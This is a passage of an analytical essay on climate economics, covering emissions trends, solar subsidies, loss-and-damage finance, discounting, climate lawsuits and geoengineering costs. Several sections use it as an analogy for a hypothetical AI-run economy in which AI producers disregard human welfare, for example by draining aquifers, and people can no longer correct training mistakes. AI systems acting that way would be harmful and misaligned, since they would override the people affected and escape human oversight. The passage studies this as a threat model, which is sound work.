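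The war in Iran explains much of the drop. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil tankers, and high prices led people to use less oil. Oil emissions are on course to drop from 12.84 to 12.59 billion tonnes, while coal emissions rise by 0.6% to 15.81 billion, according to Business Today's *Global fossil CO₂ emissions to fall in 2026* (2026). If oil emissions had stayed level, total fossil emissions would have risen by about 0.2%.

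That comparison slightly overstates the war's effect, because some drivers would have switched to electric cars anyway. According to the French magazine We Demain (2026), Friedlingstein attributes about half of the fall to the war, which would leave an underlying decline of 0.2%. Either way, the trend is close to flat. Corinne Le Quéré, another scientist on the project, expects emissions to rebound once the oil tensions ease, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026).

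A flat trend is still an achievement when the world keeps using more energy. A companion study led by Le Quéré finds that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise have added. According to the project's press release, clean technology meets two thirds of the rise in demand itself, which is a different quantity. The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electricity met only about 40% of new energy demand in 2025. The study's estimate and the Commission's could both be right, because a unit of solar power that replaces coal avoids more carbon dioxide than its share of the world's energy would suggest.

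The year's growth in clean technology avoids around 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and solar and wind account for 95% of that. We Demain reports that researchers expect clean technology to offset only 64 to 79% of emissions growth by 2028, even if deployment speeds up. That share has to pass 100% before clean energy alone can bring emissions down.

Forty countries achieved absolute decoupling between 2016 and 2025, significantly cutting their fossil emissions while their economies grew, compared with 22 in the decade before. The count depends on the period, and HeadTopics' *Globale CO₂-Emissionen sinken um 0,4 Prozent auf 38,2 Gigatonnen* (2026) gives 59 countries for 2019–2025. India has not achieved it, and its emissions are set to rise by 4.4% in 2026.

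China's emissions will probably determine when the world total peaks. Half the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid are in China, and the Global Carbon Project expects the country's fossil emissions to fall by 0.9% this year. In the first half of 2026, coal supplied less than half of China's electricity for the first time, according to Villa Ángela Prensa's *Vea cómo China finalmente logró frenar el aumento vertiginoso de sus emisiones* (2026). Yet the country's coal plants generated 3.4% more power than a year earlier, and power companies opened another 30 gigawatts of coal capacity. Coal power grew more slowly than total electricity generation, much as emissions grow more slowly than the economy under relative decoupling.

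Cheap solar power also has little effect on emissions from land. These are expected to rise to 5.1 billion tonnes, partly because of peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia, where El Niño has brought drought. People start nearly all of the peat fires, and cheaper solar panels give them no reason to stop. Land emissions are expected to push total carbon dioxide emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025.

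### Who paid while solar power was expensive

Pakistan's farmers could buy cheap panels because earlier buyers had paid high prices for decades. Bell Laboratories in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The early cells were so expensive that they were used mainly in satellites, which had few other sources of power. Governments paid for most of those satellites. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government funded research and bought panels in bulk. Japan subsidised rooftop systems from 1994.

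Germany created the first really large market for solar power. A law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity for 20 years at a fixed price of about 50 euro cents a kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for power at the time. Anyone with a roof could make a safe profit. By 2010 Germany had over 40% of the world's solar capacity, despite being fairly cloudy. Electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge, which reached 6.88 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2017.

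Chinese solar manufacturers expanded to supply Germany and its neighbours, with land and tax breaks from local governments and loans from state banks. When European demand weakened, China introduced its own guaranteed price for solar power in 2011 and became the largest market as well as the largest producer. It stopped offering national subsidies to new large solar plants in 2021, by which time they could compete with coal.

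It is hard to tell how much these policies lowered costs, because a learning curve shows only that costs fell as capacity grew. Costs may have fallen for other reasons, and people may have bought more panels because they were cheaper. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. A rule based on time did almost as well as one based on total production, because production usually grows at a steady percentage rate, which makes the two rules hard to tell apart. If time alone made panels cheap, they would have become cheap without Germany's spending.

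In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied why the cost of solar panels fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They calculated how much of the fall came from factors such as cell efficiency, the amount and price of silicon, and factory size, then examined what had caused each improvement. They attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, which gave firms a reason to build bigger factories and do their own research, and much of the rest to public research funding.

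The exact share depends on judgements about what firms would have done with fewer customers. But private buyers would almost certainly not have paid several times the going rate for electricity over many years, and without buyers at that price manufacturers would have had a far smaller market in which to learn. Once governments had created the demand, competition also did much to lower panel prices, as German manufacturers lost most of their business to Chinese firms that could make panels for less.

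Governments have subsidised fossil fuels as well as solar power, so solar never competed on fair terms. It might have needed less help if coal and oil companies had paid for the damage they caused. But a government would have had to make them pay, so this doesn't show that markets correct environmental harm by themselves.

Germany's decision is also hard to explain by the $20 price. The country bears a small share of the world's climate damage, and its solar subsidies cost much more per tonne of avoided carbon dioxide than that share could justify. Most of the benefit of cheaper panels went to other countries. But the Greens were in the governing coalition, many voters wanted to replace nuclear power, and politicians hoped for a new export industry.

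This history supports the optimists in one respect, because solar power became cheap without nearly 200 governments having to agree. A few rich countries paid to support it for a limited period, for their own reasons, and permanently changed the choice facing everyone else. Once solar power is cheap, a hostile government can slow its spread but will struggle to reverse it. The Energy Transitions Commission judges that US federal policy in 2026 has kept the American energy transition from speeding up but has not stopped it.

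### Whether decoupling counts imports, and whether it is fast enough

A country can cut its official emissions by closing its steelworks and buying steel from abroad, but this just moves the emissions to another country. To account for this, researchers also calculate consumption emissions, which include the carbon dioxide released in making a country's imports and exclude what it released in making its exports.

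In 2021, Klaus Hubacek and colleagues compared both measures for 116 countries. Between 2015 and 2018, 32 of the countries cut emissions within their borders while their economies grew, and 23 did the same for consumption emissions. Imports therefore explain some of the apparent progress, but not all of it. The world as a whole has no imports, so moving emissions between countries cannot explain why global fossil emissions are flat.

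The pace is a more serious problem. If fossil emissions halved over 25 years at a steady rate, people would still release about 690 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in that time. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would add 0.3°C of warming, compared with 0.43°C if emissions stayed at today's level. The fall in 2026, about 0.15 billion tonnes, avoids less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

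Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that 11 rich countries had cut their consumption emissions while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019. At those rates, the countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries should stop pursuing growth. Their calculation assumes that past rates continue, but a learning curve gives some reason to expect faster cuts. Solar power was a small part of the energy supply for most of the years they studied. Even so, emissions would have to fall several times faster than they did.

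Several things slow the shift away from fossil fuels even where clean power is cheap. A new solar plant competes easily with a new coal plant, but the owners of an existing coal plant have already paid to build it, and they will run it as long as it earns more than its coal and upkeep cost. People also use more energy when it is cheap. And if one country's demand for oil falls, the price drops and buyers elsewhere burn some of the oil that country saved.

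Around 40% of emissions come from activities such as aviation, shipping, industrial heat and farming, where clean methods still cost more. The Energy Transitions Commission thinks heavy industry will need carbon prices and other public support, and says progress has been quick only where the economics were already favourable.

The clearest evidence on markets comes from machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. A solar panel gives its owner cheap power and helps the climate, but buried carbon dioxide is of almost no use to whoever pays to bury it. Without a rule or a subsidy, the only customers are companies and people who feel obliged to clean up. In 2025, new removal methods, which include these machines but not tree planting, took about 2 million tonnes out of the air (according to We Demain), as much as the world emits in half an hour.

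### Why countries clean up smoke before carbon

Some economists have argued that prosperity corrects environmental harm. In the 1990s Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared pollution and income across many countries. Several kinds of pollution, including sulphur dioxide in city air, rose as poor countries grew richer, then fell once they reached a middle income, in most cases below $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. On a graph, this pattern looks like an upside-down U. Other economists named it the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar curve for inequality.

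The curve describes sulphur dioxide in rich countries fairly well, and people there had obvious reasons to act. In December 1952, a smog in London killed at least 4,000 people within weeks, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956. The victims, polluters and legislators all lived in the same country, and the air improved soon after people began burning less coal at home.

Carbon dioxide emissions fit the environmental Kuznets curve badly. In 1995, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden estimated that emissions would start to fall only when income passed $35,000 a head. Almost no country was that rich at the time, so the estimate was close to a guess. David Stern's 2004 review, *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, concluded that the statistical evidence was weak even for many local pollutants, and that some developing countries were adopting cleaner standards well before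 they became rich.

Governments price city smoke more fully than carbon dioxide mostly because each country bears a larger share of the damage from its own smoke. That share is nearly all of the damage, so the government charges nearly the full amount. A country may bear only a tenth or a hundredth of the damage from its carbon dioxide, which limits the price its government will charge. As people grow richer, they will pay more for clean air, but most of the benefit of a country's carbon cuts still goes to other countries.

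Many of the 40 countries that have decoupled are rich, so income may matter for carbon dioxide too. Rich countries can afford new equipment, and their economies depend more on services. But the United States and Germany grew rich long before their emissions began to fall, and the timing of new technology and laws predicts the change better than any level of income. Grossman and Krueger warned that the process was not automatic, and thought that public demand for regulation was the strongest link between income and cleaner air.

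Concern about smoke has also reduced carbon dioxide emissions, because both come from burning coal. To calm an angry public after severe smog in Beijing in January 2013, the Chinese government declared a "war on pollution", closed old boilers and restricted coal burning near big cities. Energy security has been another motive. The 2026 oil shortage has sped up the adoption of renewables in emerging economies, according to an International Energy Agency study described in HeadTopics' *Global Fossil Fuel Emissions Set to Fall 0.4 Percent in 2026* (2026).

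The correction so far has come from people with several different aims. Residents wanted breathable air, voters wanted nuclear plants closed, officials wanted exports and independence from foreign oil, and families wanted lower bills. The climate benefited partly by luck, because solar panels happen to serve all of these aims. If the cheapest new source of power had been a dirtier one, the same markets would have made warming worse, as they did for most of the twentieth century.

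### Whether AI producers would have a clean alternative

An AI-run economy might well deal with carbon dioxide faster than people have. An AI producer that minimized its electricity costs would buy solar panels and batteries whether or not anyone cared about the climate. Costs would also fall faster if factories multiplied quickly. At a 20% learning rate, an industry whose total capacity doubled every year would cut its costs by a fifth every year.

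Faster learning would make harmful methods cheaper as well as clean ones, since the price of drilling rigs and pumps can also fall. When both kinds of method run on electricity, cheap power helps both. For example, making fresh water from seawater takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, while pumping the same amount from a well 100 metres deep takes about half a kilowatt-hour. If electricity became ten times cheaper, desalination would become affordable almost everywhere near a coast, but a factory above an aquifer would still save money by draining it, until the water level had sunk very deep or somebody charged for the water.

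A method that is clean at one scale can also be harmful at a larger one. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 19 trillion watts. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre, so supplying all of it would take around 1.9 million square kilometres, about the area of Mexico. People could spare that much desert and rooftop. At a hundred times today's energy use, the farms would need more land than the Earth has. They would compete with crops long before energy use grew that much, and arable land is one of the resources that run out in Critch's story.

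Producers could use nuclear power, including fusion if it ever works, to save land. But nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Human energy use now releases a trivial amount of heat, about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundredfold increase would raise this to nearly 4 watts, which would warm the planet about as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Heat per unit of energy would then replace carbon per unit of energy as the last factor in the Kaya identity, and no invention could bring it near zero. Solar farms avoid most of this problem because they mainly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

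A hundredfold increase in energy use is just under seven doublings. That would take more than two centuries at today's growth of 1 to 2% a year, but less than 14 years if energy use doubled every two years. Nobody knows whether an AI-run economy could grow that fast, and it might move much of its industry into space before it reached these limits. The figures do show that some harms on Earth cannot be avoided by switching to a cleaner substitute. Someone would have to limit total production, and a market does not do that when every firm gains by producing more.

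Even where a harmful activity has a substitute, somebody would have to pay for the substitute while it was expensive. German households paid for solar power because their elected parliament required it, and many of them approved. Governments could do the same for a groundwater-saving factory or a compact farm, and the solar case suggests that a few willing buyers might be enough. AI systems might find the improvements with less trial production, which would shorten the expensive period.

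The buyers would need enough money to influence the companies, though. The retired workers in Critch's story could buy only from firms that protected the groundwater, but by the later stages the companies trade mainly with one another. If people made up 2% of sales at a factory managed by software, and its other customers had no use for a river, the factory could lose every human customer and keep 98% of its revenue. A government could still tax the factory to raise money for the alternative, as long as it was able to collect the taxes.

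## Future generations and poor countries, who bear harm they did not choose

A factory that earns only 2% of its revenue from people can ignore their complaints about a river without losing much revenue. People in the poorest countries, who burn little fuel but suffer much of the damage from it, have about as little influence over the fossil economy. The same is true of people born in later centuries, who will live with warming that earlier generations caused.

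### Why the victims cannot stop the harm

People who suffer from a neighbour's pollution can usually stop buying from the polluter, vote for a stricter law, sue, or pay the polluter to stop. Londoners who breathed the smog of 1952 could vote against politicians who failed to act. The roughly 330,000 inhabitants of Vanuatu, an island state in the South Pacific, have no vote in the United States or China, and they buy too little from either for a boycott to matter.

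Paying polluters to cut emissions doesn't work for poor countries either. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, and a poor country bears a hundredth of it, or $2. A foreign power station could avoid emitting a tonne for $50, but the country would lose money by offering more than $2. Thirty such countries could split the $50 and all come out ahead, but each would gain more by free riding and letting the other 29 pay.

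Counting damage in money also understates what the poor lose. If a flood destroys a $3,000 house and a $300,000 house, the family in the cheaper house may have lost everything it owned, but its loss adds only a hundredth as much to the total. Some economists correct for this by giving extra weight to losses among the poor, but many official estimates do not.

People who do not exist yet cannot use any of these remedies. They depend entirely on what living people choose to do for them.

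### How unequal emissions and damage are

Althor, Watson and Fuller (2016), in *Global mismatch between greenhouse gas emissions and the burden of climate change*, compared 179 countries' greenhouse gas emissions in 2010 with an index of their vulnerability to climate change. The index combines 22 indicators of disasters, lost habitat, ill health and damage to industry. Of the 36 highest emitters, 20 were in the least vulnerable category. Six countries had very low emissions and acute vulnerability: Comoros, Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Althor and colleagues call these countries "forced riders" and expect that better data on small islands would lengthen the list.

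The correlation is moderate (−0.4), so there are many exceptions. The ranking also uses each country's total emissions, which makes populous countries look worse. Counting emissions per person removes China, Brazil and the United Kingdom from the group of high emitters with low vulnerability to climate change, but the United States, Russia and Australia remain in it.

Researchers can estimate how much harm one country's emissions have already done to another. A 2022 study ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then reran it for each country without that country's emissions from 1990 onwards. The researchers used the difference in global temperature between the runs to estimate the temperature change in every other country. They then used the past relation between temperature and economic growth to estimate how much income each country had gained or lost by 2014.

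The five largest emitters in this calculation (the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and India) together caused about $6 trillion in losses. American emissions alone lowered income per person by around 1 to 2% across much of South America, Africa and southern Asia. They raised it by more than 3% in Canada, Russia and Scandinavia, where a warmer climate makes some work easier, though the estimates of these gains are much less certain. These do not cancel the losses, because the people who lose income receive none of the gains.

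Economists disagree about how much a hot year permanently reduces growth, and estimates of total damage depend heavily on this. They also depend on the date from which emissions are counted, and science cannot settle which date is fair. Moving the start back to 1960 makes the damage attributed to many European countries more than five times as large, because they industrialised early.

The same kind of evidence can be used against companies. In *Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2024) link the emissions of large fossil fuel firms to specific damage and argue that the scientific case for liability is settled. Courts have yet to resolve the legal case, and Boulder's lawsuit has been in litigation for eight years.

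The mismatch between who caused the emissions and who is harmed will probably grow. *Sea-level rise drives unequal erosion of global ecosystem service value* projects that countries with low past emissions per person will bear a disproportionate share of the losses as the sea damages ecosystems people benefit from. Under an intermediate emissions scenario, the imbalance is projected to be greater in 2100 than in 2050.

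### What poor countries have received

In 2022 governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage for countries that climate change has already harmed. It covers sudden disasters, slow changes such as rising seas, and losses that have no market price, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. All contributions are voluntary. Countries pledged about $661 million at COP28 in 2023 but only about $144 million more over the next two years, according to Climate Funds Update (2026).

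By November 2026 the loss and damage fund had received pledges of $822 million and paid out nothing, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). The World Bank, which holds the money, had $474 million available in July. Donors had signed agreements for another $128 million but had not paid it, and had promised nearly $197 million without signing agreements, according to Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026) for the Third World Network.

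The fund's first call for proposals drew 176 requests from 119 countries, totaling $2.8 billion. It has set aside $342 million for them, about 12% of the total. In July the board put off its first decisions until December because it had not reviewed most of the requests, according to Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026).

Board members from developing countries put the economic damage at about $395 billion in 2025 alone, according to Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. Everything donors have ever pledged would cover about 18 hours of that. TRT World's *Disaster relief fund for poor nations set to launch from next year* cites estimates of need from $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030, and the loss and damage fund would be tiny beside any of them. Governments have not settled which countries are "particularly vulnerable"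 and so qualify for money, as allAfrica's *Who Qualifies for Loss and Damage Funding?* explains. At COP31 they dropped a sentence recognising the importance of adequate and predictable resources, according to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026).

Nepal needed the fund's help in August 2026, after a glacier collapsed in the Himalayas and the flood killed more than 1,400 people and left another 5,000 missing. Early studies concluded that warming had probably contributed. Rebuilding will cost more than $4.8 billion, about a tenth of the country's annual output, according to Grist's *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing*. The fund's board held a special meeting and set aside $20 million, or 0.4% of the cost, which Nepal must still apply for. The day after COP31 ended, India promised $1.6 billion, 80 times as much. India has contributed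 far less to warming than the United States or Europe, but it is Nepal's neighbour and wants influence there.

Money spent earlier might have saved many of those lives. The Irish Times' *Fight to make climate polluters pay for crushing poor countries at Cop31* (2026) contrasts Nepal with the Swiss village of Blatten, which the authorities evacuated before a similar collapse buried it in 2025. Nepal had flood gauges, but Grist reports that one river sensor showed normal water levels and the flood destroyed it before its next reading, due ten minutes later.

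Other climate finance is much larger, though little of it goes to the poorest countries. Rich countries provided or mobilised $136.7 billion in 2024, of which low-income countries received $9.6 billion, according to OECD figures in Libnanews' *Financing the climate without increasing debt* (2026). Public lenders provided more than twice as much in loans as in grants. A country that borrows to rebuild after a flood pays for damage that others mostly caused.

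### How each generation passes the problem on

Unlike future generations, poor countries can object at the annual climate conferences. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that the divide between generations is harder to overcome than the divide between countries. He starts from a simplified case in which generations do not overlap and each can benefit itself in ways that harm later ones.

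Suppose each generation can save $50 by emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide that does $200 of damage to the next. If every generation emits, each one after the first saves $50 but suffers $200 of damage, leaving it $150 worse off than if none had emitted. But by the time a generation chooses, it cannot undo the damage from the previous one's emissions, and it is still $50 better off if it emits.

The numbers are the same as for the ten countries that could each cut a tonne for $50, but the countries can sign an agreement, monitor one another and punish cheats, which leaves each of them $150 better off. The first generation gains nothing from an agreement because it inherited no damage, and the last generation cannot punish it for breaking one. Gardiner calls the result intergenerational buck-passing. He adds that people who benefit from delay are tempted to accept weak arguments for it, especially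 when the victims are not there to respond.

Real generations overlap, and most parents care what happens to their children. Gardiner accepts this, but caring about one's grandchildren does little to protect people living in 2300. Earlier generations have also left later ones a great deal besides pollution, including medicine, roads and cheap solar panels.

John Broome has suggested making future generations pay for their own protection. A government could borrow $50, spend it on cutting emissions, and leave the debt to the next generation, which would repay $50 and avoid $200 of damage. Nobody would have to make a sacrifice. Broome thinks sacrifice would be fairer, but that governments are more likely to act if they don't have to ask for it. The scheme would need lenders willing to wait a very long time, and a government could easily spend the money on something else.

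### What damage in 200 years is worth today

Economists compare present costs with future benefits by discounting, which gives a sum of money less weight the later it arrives:

value today = damage ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, $1 million of damage in 200 years is worth about $62,000 today. At 4.3%, it is worth about $220. A government would therefore spend $50,000 now to prevent the damage if it used the lower rate, but would refuse to spend even $300 if it used the higher one.

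Both rates come from the debate that followed the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government. Stern's rate was about 1.4%, and William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, defended rates of around 4% or more. Economists usually build the rate from three numbers:

discount rate = pure time preference + (inequality aversion × growth in income per person)

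Pure time preference is how much less someone's welfare counts merely because it comes later. Inequality aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set pure time preference at 0.1%, inequality aversion at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus set them at 1.5%, 2 and 1.4%, which gives 4.3%.

Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to give their suffering less weight. He discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year only because humanity might die out for reasons other than climate change, leaving no one to protect. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year, a person's welfare in 200 years counts for about a twentieth of the same welfare today, before adjusting for future people being richer.

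Nordhaus replied that the rate should fit how people actually save and invest. If other investments earn 4.3% a year, $220 invested today would grow to $1 million in 200 years, so spending more than $220 now to prevent $1 million of climate damage then would leave future people poorer than investing the money would. He also imagined scientists discovering a flaw in the climate that would cost 0.1% of the world's consumption every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, by Stern's method, people today should give up as much as 56% of a year's consumption to remove it, even though their descendants would be far richer. Nordhaus still wanted governments to tax carbon, starting low and raising the tax over time.

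Nordhaus is right that it would be odd to impoverish people now to benefit much richer people later. But his comparison with other investments works only if somebody sets the $220 aside and nobody spends it for two centuries. Market rates also reflect how patient living people with money are with their own savings, which doesn't settle what anyone owes to people born in 2200.

Few economists now defend either extreme. In a 2018 study, Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting. The median discount rate they gave was 2%, which makes the $1 million worth about $19,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the same rate in 2023 to estimate the social cost of carbon at $190 a tonne. Its estimate was $120 at a rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

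All these figures assume that people will keep getting richer, but a less habitable Earth could prevent that. If income per person fell by 1% a year, Nordhaus's formula would give a discount rate of −0.5%, and $1 million of damage in 200 years would count as about $2.7 million today. A high discount rate therefore justifies ignoring a harm that would ruin the economy only if one has already assumed that the economy will survive it.

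### What courts and ombudsmen have done

Vanuatu could not pay or outvote the large emitters, but it got the International Court of Justice, the world's highest court, to examine their duties. A group of Pacific law students proposed seeking the court's opinion in 2019, Vanuatu adopted the proposal, and the UN General Assembly made the request in 2023. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that every state has a duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that governments should take future generations into account. The duty comes from customary law as well as the climate treaties, so a country that leaves the treaties still has it. A state that fails in its duty may have to pay compensation if a victim can show a sufficiently direct link between its losses and that failure.

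The opinion is not binding. Vanuatu then sought a General Assembly resolution to put it into practice, but the assembly cannot compel states to cut emissions either. The court can rule on a claim for compensation only if the accused state has accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for cases in general. For now the opinion matters because national judges and negotiators can cite it.

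National courts have had more effect. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, requiring the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government closed one coal plant early and restricted others, and the country narrowly met the target, partly because of the pandemic. The order worked because Dutch governments obey Dutch courts. Urgenda had also claimed to speak for future generations, but the higher courts relied on the rights of people already living in the Netherlands.

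Germany's Constitutional Court came closer to protecting future generations in 2021. It ruled that the country's climate law left too many of the emissions cuts until after 2030, when only drastic restrictions on people's freedom would achieve them. The government soon raised its target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55% to 65%. The Germans who won the case were young enough to face those restrictions themselves. The court rejected complaints from people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

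In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves endangered them. It found that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life by doing too little about emissions. The judgment is binding, but the court cannot force a country to comply, and within about two months both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared the country was already doing enough. On the day of the Swiss ruling, the court also rejected a case brought by six young people from Portugal against 33 countries, including their own. It held that the 32 foreign governments had no legal responsibility to them under the human rights convention.

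Some parliaments have appointed officials to speak for people who are not yet born. Israel created such a post in 2001 and left it empty after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 but merged the office into that of its general ombudsman in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, but public bodies may reject the commissioner's advice if they explain why. Each post got its power from a law that the representatives of living voters could repeal.

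These victories went mostly to people who could bring a claim against a government in its own courts. Foreigners did much worse, and future generations benefited when their interests happened to match those of people alive now.

### Whether people without power would fare better under AI

People in an AI-run economy would depend on the restraint of AI producers, as Vanuatu depends on the restraint of large emitters. Whether they would be as exposed as Vanuatu depends on which of its current advantages they still had.

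Poor countries hold a majority in the UN General Assembly, which helped them obtain the court's opinion. Rich governments take those votes into account because they want cooperation on trade and security in return. People in an AI-run economy might also keep their elections, and a parliament could still pass a law to protect groundwater. But officials could enforce the law only if they were able to cut off a factory's electricity or seize its money, and in Critch's story they can no longer do either.

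Poor countries also have allies and can sometimes make their problems a burden on others. India had its own reasons to help Nepal. From 2016 the European Union committed €6 billion to support refugees in Turkey, largely because European governments did not want them to travel further. An AI producer would have less to gain from such an alliance, and it has no schools, housing or elections that migration could affect. People would also have nowhere to go if the damage were global.

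Sympathy inside the powerful group has probably helped most. Urgenda's supporters were Dutch, and German voters paid for early solar power, which helped make panels cheaper for Pakistani farmers later. Askell and colleagues point out that companies consist of people who care how their products affect others, as employees at technology firms have shown. A company with no employees would lose this check. Its AI systems might provide a replacement, and a system that reliably gave weight to human welfare in every decision could protect people better than a few troubled engineers do. But this protection would depend on how developers had trained the systems, and people who had lost power could not easily correct training mistakes.

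In other ways, people who had lost power to AI would be much better placed than the unborn. Billions of them would be alive to describe what was happening to their water, so they would not need an ombudsman to guess at their wishes. If the damage came within a few decades, it would also fall on many of the people who had built the AI-run economy. People who expect to suffer from their own decisions have a selfish reason to hold back, which Gardiner's first generation lacks.

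The main difference from climate victims is that people who lose power to AI would once have been in charge. While they still are, they can write laws, keep shares in the companies, and reserve land and water for human use, whereas nobody born in 2200 can influence a law passed today. The comparison therefore fits better after people lose power than before.

In an AI-run economy, people could not protect themselves by numbers alone. More than a billion people live in the least developed countries, yet their governments could not get the loss and damage fund filled. Workers have often gained power from their numbers by going on strike, but strikes would achieve little against firms that did not need their labour.

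Claims that people secured while they had power can also lose much of their value once that power is gone. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux, who had been strong enough to make it negotiate, and in 1877 it took the land back after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Sioux were owed compensation, which with interest came to about $106 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. The treaty still supported their claim in an American court a century later, but it had not kept miners off the land. Similarly, people who reserved an aquifer for themselves before handing the economy over to AIs would need a way to stop the AIs from pumping it, as well as a valid title.

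## Solar geoengineering by a single country or company

Global warming is the work of a great many emitters, none of which could change the planet's temperature by much alone. Solar geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, might let a single country or company change the climate for everyone, even if nearly all the others held back.

### How particles in the stratosphere cool the Earth

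The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, in the stratosphere, a dry layer of air above nearly all weather. Over some weeks, the gas turns into fine droplets of sulphuric acid. Winds carry the droplets around the world, and they reflect some sunlight into space.

Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991 and lowered the Earth's average temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two, according to *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015). Sulphur pollution from burning coal and oil also reflects sunlight, but rain washes it out of the lower air within days or weeks. In the stratosphere it lasts 12 to 18 months (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*), so a much smaller amount can cool the Earth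 as much. Researchers still disagree by a factor of two about some of the basic physics of the particles.

The droplets would offset the heat trapped by carbon dioxide by reducing sunlight, which supplies most of the energy that evaporates water. The Earth could therefore return to its old average temperature and still get less rain. Most studies predict less rain overall but more frequent heavy downpours, according to E-International Relations' *Silver Lining in the Clouds* (2024). The droplets would also speed up the reactions that destroy ozone, and the oceans would keep becoming more acidic as they absorbed carbon dioxide.

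The effect on rain depends on where the aircraft fly. In 2013 James Haywood and colleagues found that three of the four driest summers between 1900 and 2010 in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had followed large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere. In their climate model, injecting particles only in the north caused drought in the Sahel, and injecting them only in the south made it greener. A country that flew only from its own territory could therefore do more harm than an international programme that spread the particles evenly.

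The physicist David Keith told a New York meeting in September 2026 that 25 years of research on solar geoengineering had found no "showstoppers", and that the harms looked small compared with the benefits (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026)). He was talking about fairly small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, so his conclusion does not apply to a country that acts alone and does it badly.

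Stopping suddenly would also be dangerous, because the particles would fall out within a year or two and the warming they had masked would return within a few years. Francisco Estrada, an economist in Mexico, and his colleagues studied a programme that limits warming in 2100 to about 2.8°C, compared with 4.5°C if emissions went unchecked without it. They found that the programme would be worthwhile only if the chance of an interruption was a small fraction of 1% a year, or if any phase-out took more than 15 years, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Il termination shock può aggravare i danni climatici*. Even a 0.3% chance each year adds up to 26% over a century. If people also cut emissions sharply, less masked warming would return, and the programme would be worthwhile even with a risk of interruption of up to 10% a year.

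In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that such a rebound would be fairly easy to prevent. The particles linger for months, so another country with spare aircraft could take over before much warming returned, and every country would have a reason to want this. Their argument depends on the same low cost that makes it possible for one country to act alone.

### What it would cost

Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs*, asked aircraft and engine makers what it would take to put aerosols into the stratosphere. They concluded that no existing aircraft could do it, because airliners and business jets cannot fly high enough and fighters cannot stay at that altitude. They designed a new aircraft, about as heavy as a medium-sized airliner but with twice the wing area and four engines. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board to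 make sulphur dioxide, which weighs twice as much as the sulphur burned.

Their programme aims to halve the rate of warming. It would start with 8 aircraft making about 4,000 flights in the first year and grow to 95 aircraft making about 60,000 flights in the fifteenth. By then it would cool the Earth by 0.3°C. Developing the aircraft and preparing to fly them would take about seven years and cost about $3.5 billion. Running the programme would then cost an average of $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years, or about $1,400 per tonne of sulphur dioxide.

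Cutting emissions is far more expensive than cooling the Earth with aircraft. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.45°C of warming, so avoiding 0.3°C would mean emitting about 670 billion tonnes less. At $50 a tonne, that would cost more than $33 trillion, while the aircraft would cost about $4 billion a year by the time they produced the same cooling. However, the aircraft would have to keep flying indefinitely to maintain the cooling, while the effect of the emissions cuts would last.

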